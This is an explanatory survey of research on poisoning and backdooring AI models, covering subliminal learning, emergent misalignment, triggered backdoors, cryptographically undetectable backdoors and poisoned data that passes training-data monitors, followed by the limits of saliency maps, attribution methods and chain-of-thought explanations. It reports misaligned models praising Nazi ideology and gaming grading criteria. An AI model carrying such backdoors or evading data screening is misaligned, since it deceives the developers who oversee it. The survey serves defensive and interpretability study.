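A filter could catch documents full of random tokens, but training on other data can give a model a behaviour that has no visible sign in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. They then trained a "student", which began as a copy of the same original model, on only these numbers, and it learned to prefer that animal too.

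Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. The model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher model told to love Trump. Inspecting the lists would not have helped much to detect the preference, since a simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

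The effect is also inconsistent. The student model came to favor some of the animals less, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans".

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt was the same as in training and in 12.9% when it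 had none, compared with 8.9% before training. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker, but it remains a hazard for developers who train one model on another's output, since they would not know what to look for.

Training a model on a narrow fault can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazi ideology or suggesting hiring a hitman. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

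Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching, so the difference must come from the context. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intention behind an answer. They also produced models that were misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, which is a backdoor in the sense used here.

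Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in many model families and with several kinds of training, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Two studies help explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) reports that being harmful in general achieves a lower training loss than being harmful only in the narrow domain, so training favours the broader rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts tended to draw more harmful answers the closer they were to the training data in the original model's representations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

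*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Diluting poisoned training data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model told to answer only in German. Every prompt in this set came from a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

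Training longer on the poison alone had no effect, and with twenty times as much poison, at most 4% of answers were in German. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared.

A small image classifier behaved similarly. Its training data included 500 poisoned images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The trained network classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean digits from the other classes instead lowered it to 6.2%, so clean data strengthened the attack only when it resembled the poison.

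Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has one weight for the task (continuing number lists) and one for the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so either could account for the German. Suppose there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and the clean ones match the poison exactly except for the trigger and the trait. The model then minimises

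$$n_p\,(1 - w_{\text{task}} - w_{\text{trigger}})^2 + (a + n_c)\,w_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,w_{\text{trigger}}^2$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are penalties that keep the weights small. The task is a much larger feature than a single name, so it needs less weight to have the same effect, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. Clean examples contain the task but no German, so they act as an extra penalty on the task's weight. The solution is

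$$w_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}$$

With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give the trigger a weight of 0.03 and the task a weight of 0.96. An ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so the trait does not appear there. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises the trigger's weight to 0.76.

When there is a great deal of clean data, the last term vanishes and only the number of poisoned examples matters. This fits the result of Souly and colleagues, whose models always had plenty of ordinary text to contrast with the poison. But the regression does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Gemma could also learn it when the researchers trained all its weights, which is evidence that LoRA is not the whole cause of subliminal learning. In most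 of those runs, though, the backdoor faded as training continued.

The finding also affects a safety technique. Developers can include an explicit request for bad behaviour in the training prompts, as with the insecure code that a user had asked for, so that the model does not learn to behave badly unasked. Clarke and colleagues applied this to examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. Qwen3-8B trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the prompt included the same request. When four fifths of the training data was clean, that rate was 15.7%, but the rate under a normal prompt stayed at about 4.5%. A developer would have found almost nothing by checking the suspicious dataset by itself or by testing the finished model only with normal prompts.

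### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspecting the finished model has a limit of its own. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company may return an honest network $h$ or a backdoored one $\tilde{h}$, and keeps a secret key to the backdoor. A test $T$ examines the network and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

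$$\left|\,P\left(T(\tilde{h}) = 1\right) - P\left(T(h) = 1\right)\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. Efficient means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial.

Their main theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on the same kind of assumption. If the assumption holds, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in networks trained on any data by a method called random Fourier features. Even with access to every weight and all the training data, the test does practically no better than guessing. Yet the holder of the key can flip the network's answer on any input of $d$ numbers by changing about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ can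 be any positive constant. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, that is about 100 numbers out of 10,000.

A second theorem applies to every training method, but it covers a weaker kind of test that can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

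The first theorem concerns networks with a single hidden layer, so it does not describe current chatbots. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training process, including its random numbers, which someone who only edits web pages does not. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods for finding poisoned examples already exist.

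Even so, no general-purpose inspection can certify a network from an untrusted trainer, unless the cryptographic assumption is false. An inspection that finds nothing may rule out clumsy backdoors, but not these. The same goes for robustness, since a network on which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable, to any efficient test, from one with no adversarial examples. A customer would have to check how the company trained the network, including where the random numbers came from, or find a way to use the network safely without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

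### Removing a backdoor without finding it

More training on clean data may do nothing to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with little increase in size, so that its answers stay the same but gradient descent no longer changes its weights. Randomised smoothing blocks a backdoor only if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the network's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that smoothing consistently returns the wrong answer there.

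Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose asking about distant, random inputs instead. They illustrate the idea with a program for adding numbers on a dial of size $n$, where counting starts again from zero after $n - 1$. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and use the program to compute

$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

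The random number cancels out. This takes three calls to the program, and all three are correct together about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the sum with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely and doesn't require locating the faults. An attacker could have made the program fail on exactly $x + y$, but this procedure rarely gives it that sum to compute.

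The researchers proved that similar procedures remove backdoors from trained models when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about the model's internals that the user cannot check. They do require a known kind of rule relating the true answers at different inputs, so that the answer at one input can be worked out from the answers at others. They therefore do not cover tasks such as telling frogs from trucks, where no such rule is known.

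## What explanation methods compute

The procedures of Goldwasser and colleagues let someone use a suspect model without understanding it. Explanation methods are meant to provide that understanding. A faithful explanation identifies the factors that caused an output, but most methods compute something narrower, such as a slope, a difference between two outputs, or a simple model that approximates the original.

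The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map.

### Slopes and differences from a baseline

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a trained network, one input $x$ and one class, it is the slope of that class's score $S$ with respect to each input number, $\partial S / \partial x_i$. For an image, this is how fast the score would change if we changed one pixel very slightly. The slope is exact for tiny changes but may not predict the effect of larger ones. An attacker makes almost the same calculation, usually with the loss in place of the score.

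Gradient maps often look like noise, so researchers have developed variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.
- Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero as it works backwards through the network's ReLUs, which gives sharper pictures.
- GradCAM uses slopes with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, and produces a coarse map of regions.

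*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that a gradient can miss an input that matters. Its example is a function that rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input's attribution is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, also needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any information. It averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies each average by the distance that the input number has moved:

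$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program adds up the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which is 1 in the example. Integrated Gradients therefore divides that difference among the input numbers.

The baseline affects the result. For photographs it is usually a black image, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the photograph is black. A network could recognise a panda entirely by its black patches, and those patches would still score zero.

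### Switching features off

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which measures how much the output changes when a feature becomes known. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(A)$ be the model's average output when we know only the features in the set $A$. The score of feature $i$ is

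$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F| - |A| - 1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\right]$$

The fractions give equal weight to every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a lending model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a steady job and no debts, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady job, and half of applicants have no debts, whether or not they have a steady job. For an approved applicant, the average output is 0.25 when we know nothing, 0.5 when we know one of the two facts, and 1 when we know both. Learning about the job adds 0.25 if we learn it first and 0.5 if we learn it second, so its score is the average, 0.375. Having no debts gets the same score, and the two scores add up to 0.75, the full rise from 0.25 to 1.

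Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ sets of features to average over, so programs have to sample them.

The credit each feature gets also depends on how the program fills in the unknown features. Suppose a model uses only the postcode, and the data also include a race column that matches the postcode perfectly. If $v$ averages over people who resemble the applicant in the known features, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition, race and postcode each get half the credit, because they reveal the same information about the output. A common shortcut is to fill in unknown features at random from the whole dataset, which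 measures how the model uses each feature and so gives race no credit.

LIME replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. For a photograph, it divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with some patches greyed out, and runs the model $f$ on each. It then looks for the simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of the patches present, that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

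Here $L$ measures how poorly $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. LIME finds the simple rule that best matches the model on partly hidden versions of this picture. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's calculation becomes SHAP's with one particular choice of weights and no penalty.

Two explanation methods can give different results for the same model, even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line between those points, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The researchers say that preferring either result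 seems somewhat subjective.

### Concepts, training examples and internal features

A concept test measures how sensitive a class score is to an idea that people recognise, such as stripes, rather than to single pixels. The tester runs photographs with and without stripes through the network and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activity $h$ of one layer. The classifier gives a direction $v$ in which the activity becomes more "striped". For each zebra photograph, the test then computes the slope of the zebra score $S$ in that direction, $\nabla_h S \cdot v$, and counts how many slopes are positive. A positive slope means that slightly more "stripes" in that layer would raise the photograph's zebra score.

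The classifier alone would show only that the layer contains information about stripes, which the network may not use, just as race can be detected in the layers of an X-ray network that does not use it. A concept test also covers only the concepts someone thought to try. The direction may capture something else the striped photographs share.

Other methods trace an output back to the training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example $z_t$ would change if a training example $z_i$ counted for slightly more:

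$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

The last factor is the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters. The Hessian, $H$, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the rest of the data limits how far the parameters move. The first factor converts the resulting shift into a change in the test loss. With one parameter, a test slope of 0.5, a training slope of 0.4 and $H = 2$, the influence is −0.1, so giving that example more weight would lower the test loss. A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, so programs approximate it or compute it for only the last layer.

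Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activity into separate features without a list of concepts. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activity $h$ into a much longer list of readings $z$, and the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. The list is longer because superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions. The second step rebuilds the activity from the few nonzero readings. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. People or other language models then label each feature from the inputs that activate it most.

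The autoencoder's output shows which learned features are active on an input, but not whether they affected the model's output. Testing this requires turning a feature up or down and rerunning the rest of the model. The autoencoder also reconstructs the model's activity only approximately, so the explanation leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses.

### A chain of thought is an output

A language model can also write its own explanation as a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model generates this reasoning from the prompt one token at a time, by the same process that produces the answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer.

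A chain of thought shows the reasoning a model writes for a prompt, but it is not a record of the computation. The network may use a name or a dialect in the prompt that the written reasoning never mentions. To find out whether the answer depends on a particular step, someone has to change or delete that step and see whether the answer changes.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of methods, using a high attribution to predict that changing the feature would change the output can be no better than guessing. People often interpret high attributions this way.

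The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Let $\phi_j$ be the attribution of feature $j$, and let $\mu$ be the baseline, which can be one input or a whole distribution of them. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

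A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP when it ignores the known features in filling in the unknown ones. The version of SHAP that gave half the credit to an unused race column is not linear in this sense.

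A single feature is enough to show the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the test point is 1, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

- Suppose the function rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat. The attribution is 1, but small changes at the test point do nothing.
- Suppose instead that the function is 0 until 0.8, falls to −1 at 0.9, and then climbs steeply, passing through 0 at the test point. The attribution is 0, but raising the input by 0.05 raises the output by 0.5.

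The first function has the same shape as the one Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against gradients. They considered a gradient of 0 a mistake because the output had changed between the baseline and the input. But 0 is the correct value for someone who wants to know what a small change to the input would do now, and a value of 1 would mislead them.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Choose two ways in which the output might depend on feature $j$ near the test point, for example rising and falling. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide which of the two is true. Let specificity be the user's chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model where the user does worst. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

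$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a fair coin already reaches 1.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the test point, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the test point with any simple piecewise linear shape further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

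The proof builds a model that depends only on feature $j$ and has the chosen behaviour near the test point. Because the attribution method is linear and complete, the feature's attribution is the model's output at the test point minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the model further from the test point changes that average without affecting the behaviour nearby. A model that rises near the test point and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution.

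This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about whether a heat map picks out the right region.

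They propose querying the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis can change the watermark and run the model again, many times if necessary. If the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, they can calculate how many queries they need for a given reliability. In one example, the user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the user must already know which features to test.

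### Maps that barely changed when the weights were random

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether saliency maps do this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

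Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the first test because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the explanation whatever the gradients are.

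Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disputed what these tests prove. Their paper, *A Note about*, responded to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had ignored the signs of the scores and counted black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network, which makes two maps look alike. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results both with and without signs.

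Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed failed sanity checks to the choice of pictures. If a photograph contains a single object, a good map of the trained network and a map of a random network may both highlight it. They therefore trained a network on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the check.

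Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise gets an excellent score on these checks, because it never resembles the previous map. They also found that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients in a different test, which blurs parts of a picture and measures the effect on the output.

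The objection about intact lower layers does not apply when every weight is random. If a map doesn't change even then, it reveals nothing about what the network learned from its training data, at least for that picture. But passing the check is weak evidence in a method's favour, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only alongside other tests.

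### Why explanations shift

An explanation can also change greatly when the input hardly changes and the answer stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes with a method similar to PGD, but aimed to change the attribution map while keeping the label the same. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they shifted the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the truck correctly. Even random noise of that size left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three attribution methods to attack.

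Rankings of training examples by influence were fragile too. In a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers, an attack of the same size left, on average, only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one sunflower image, the attack changed the top examples from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

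The cause is curvature. If we move an input by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H_x\, \delta$$

where $H_x$ is the table of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input. In a linear model $H_x$ is zero, so the map never changes, although an attacker can still change the answer. In a deep network the gradient can turn quickly, and many tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large turn, just as they add up to a large change in the score. The same turning helps attacks that take repeated steps, such as PGD, to reach a wrong answer. But the changes that move the map most are often not the ones that move the score most, which is why the label can stay the same.

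In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues chose the new map in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat, and made another map display text saying it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six explanation methods, and the network's outputs barely changed.

They also proved a limit on such manipulation. Consider all the images that receive the same score as the original, which form a surface. If $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on this surface,

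$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the area and $d$ is the distance along the surface. With a curvature of 2 and a distance of 0.5, the gradient can turn by up to 60 degrees. The theorem covers networks with smooth bends. A ReLU network has sharp ones, where the curvature has no limit.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest replacing each ReLU with a smoother curve when computing the map. This made the maps much harder to manipulate and often recovered the original map. However, the map then describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the one that makes the decisions.

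Sparse-autoencoder readings have also proved sensitive to altered inputs, as Li and colleagues reported in May 2025 after changing a single token.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a shifting gradient map is still computed correctly. The slopes themselves differ between the two images, so a more stable explanation may require a different network. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks trained to resist attack have gradient maps that show the shapes of objects more clearly.

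## Whether explanations reveal a bias nobody was looking for

A correct, stable explanation helps against a biased network only if its reader notices the bias. This is fairly easy for someone who already suspects it. An engineer who worries that a network detects knee arthritis from a hospital's name tag on the X-ray can check whether the heat map highlights the tag. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether the engineer would notice the bias without already suspecting it.

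### Networks with a planted shortcut

The researchers needed networks with known faults to judge the explanations, so they planted the faults themselves. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. In each experiment, they added a spurious feature (a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In one case, they tagged every pre-puberty hand X-ray "MGH", as if they all came from one hospital, so a network could learn that the tag meant "pre-puberty".

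They confirmed that a network had learned the shortcut by calculating its spurious score. This takes pictures that lack the feature $c$ and that the network does not assign to the chosen class $j$, adds the feature, and measures how often the answer changes to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left(f(x + c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for the picture $x$. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays changes 180 answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

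They then tested six explanation methods. Four produce heat maps (gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation), one is a concept test, and one ranks training examples by influence. Three measures of reliability each compare two explanations:

- **Known spurious signal detection** compares the spurious network's explanation of a picture that contains the feature with an ideal explanation that marks only the feature. A high similarity is good.
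- **Cause for concern** compares the two networks' explanations of a picture without the feature, which is all that an unsuspecting engineer might have. A high similarity is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' explanations of a picture that contains the feature. A high similarity is bad here too, because the explanation would make a normal network look faulty.

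For heat maps, the researchers measured visual similarity on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

### Heat maps that highlight a tag the network ignores

When the researchers knew about the tag and explained pictures that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it fairly well. But the maps of normal networks also tended to highlight the tag, even though those networks ignored it. The table shows how closely each network's map of a tagged picture matched the ideal map of a network that uses only the tag.

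| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it, so someone who saw the tag highlighted in these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag in networks that used it, but it also gave the most false alarms. Some of the similarity may come from areas blank in both maps, so the exact scores matter less than the small gap between the two kinds of network.

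On pictures without the tag, three of the four methods had cause-for-concern scores of 0.32 to 0.42, which means the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. This difference is not a useful warning, because an engineer checking one network has no normal network to compare it with, and two sound networks trained separately may also produce different maps. A map also cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably detect a shortcut the user did not know about.

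The blurred background was harder still to detect, and the researchers had trouble identifying it from heat maps even when they knew what to look for. A heat map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there, so a highlighted background could mean that the network uses the blur, the grass or the colour of the sky.

The concept test detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When the researchers compared only the legitimate concepts, such as those a doctor would list, they found no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal networks. The influence rankings helped only with the right test picture. For a picture with the tag, a spurious network's most influential training examples included more tagged pictures. The tagged pictures all came from the same class,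 so the list could also look reassuringly consistent to someone who did not know about the tag.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

A similarity score may not predict what a person would notice, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant looked at a dog classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend using the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

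| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, spurious network | Warning, normal network | Warning, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the spurious network with any of the methods. With a warning, they rejected it only if they had the concept test.

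The results give slightly more support to explanations than that summary suggests. Unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concept tests gave the spurious network a median score of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations may have made participants more doubtful of the spurious network, but not enough to keep it out of use. A one-point difference in medians is also weak evidence, especially since warned participants who saw no explanation preferred the spurious network for no obvious reason.

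### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

These experiments support using explanations to confirm a suspected fault much more than to discover an unknown one. To confirm that a network relies on a tag, someone needs pictures with the tag and must explain the score for the class associated with it, so they must already know most of the answer.

Anyone who knows that much could also query the network directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The researchers themselves used a direct test, the spurious score, to decide which networks were faulty. This test does not flag networks that ignore the tag.

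Discovering a fault from heat maps takes some luck. Suppose a tag appears on 1 in 100 pictures and the map always highlights it. An engineer who inspects 50 pictures at random has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of seeing the tag. If the tag appears on 1 in 1,000 pictures, the chance is about 5%. An engineer who does see the tag still has to recognise that it matters and rule out a false alarm.

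The best-known case in which an explanation revealed a bias involves a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that it relied on the snow in the background. However, they had deliberately chosen training photographs with wolves in the snow to see whether people would notice. Snow is also visible, familiar and present in many pictures of wolves, so this bias was easy to spot.

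Lapuschkin and colleagues provide a better example. In 2019 they reported that heat maps had shown that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag. Nobody had planted the tag, so explanations can sometimes reveal an unknown fault. But the tag was a small, visible object on many of the horse pictures, which is the kind of feature that heat maps show best. We can't tell from such a success how many other faults the maps missed, because people rarely publish a heat map that revealed nothing. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, which may leave no object in the picture to highlight. They also cite five earlier studies in which practitioners or researchers struggled to find spurious features with explanations.

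Their experiments covered only images. For text, they cite Bastings and colleagues, who found that how well attribution methods work depends on the task and the type of shortcut.

### Factors that written reasoning leaves out

A heat map can only highlight parts of an input, while a language model can name any factor in its chain of thought, including one that nobody thought to ask about. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the factors that change their decisions.

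Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students to university. The researchers used another language model to list factors that might affect a decision, rather than writing a list of possible biases themselves. They gave it 30 sample inputs for each task, without the tested model's answers. For each factor, it then produced two versions of many applications, one that made the factor prominent and one that removed or reduced it.

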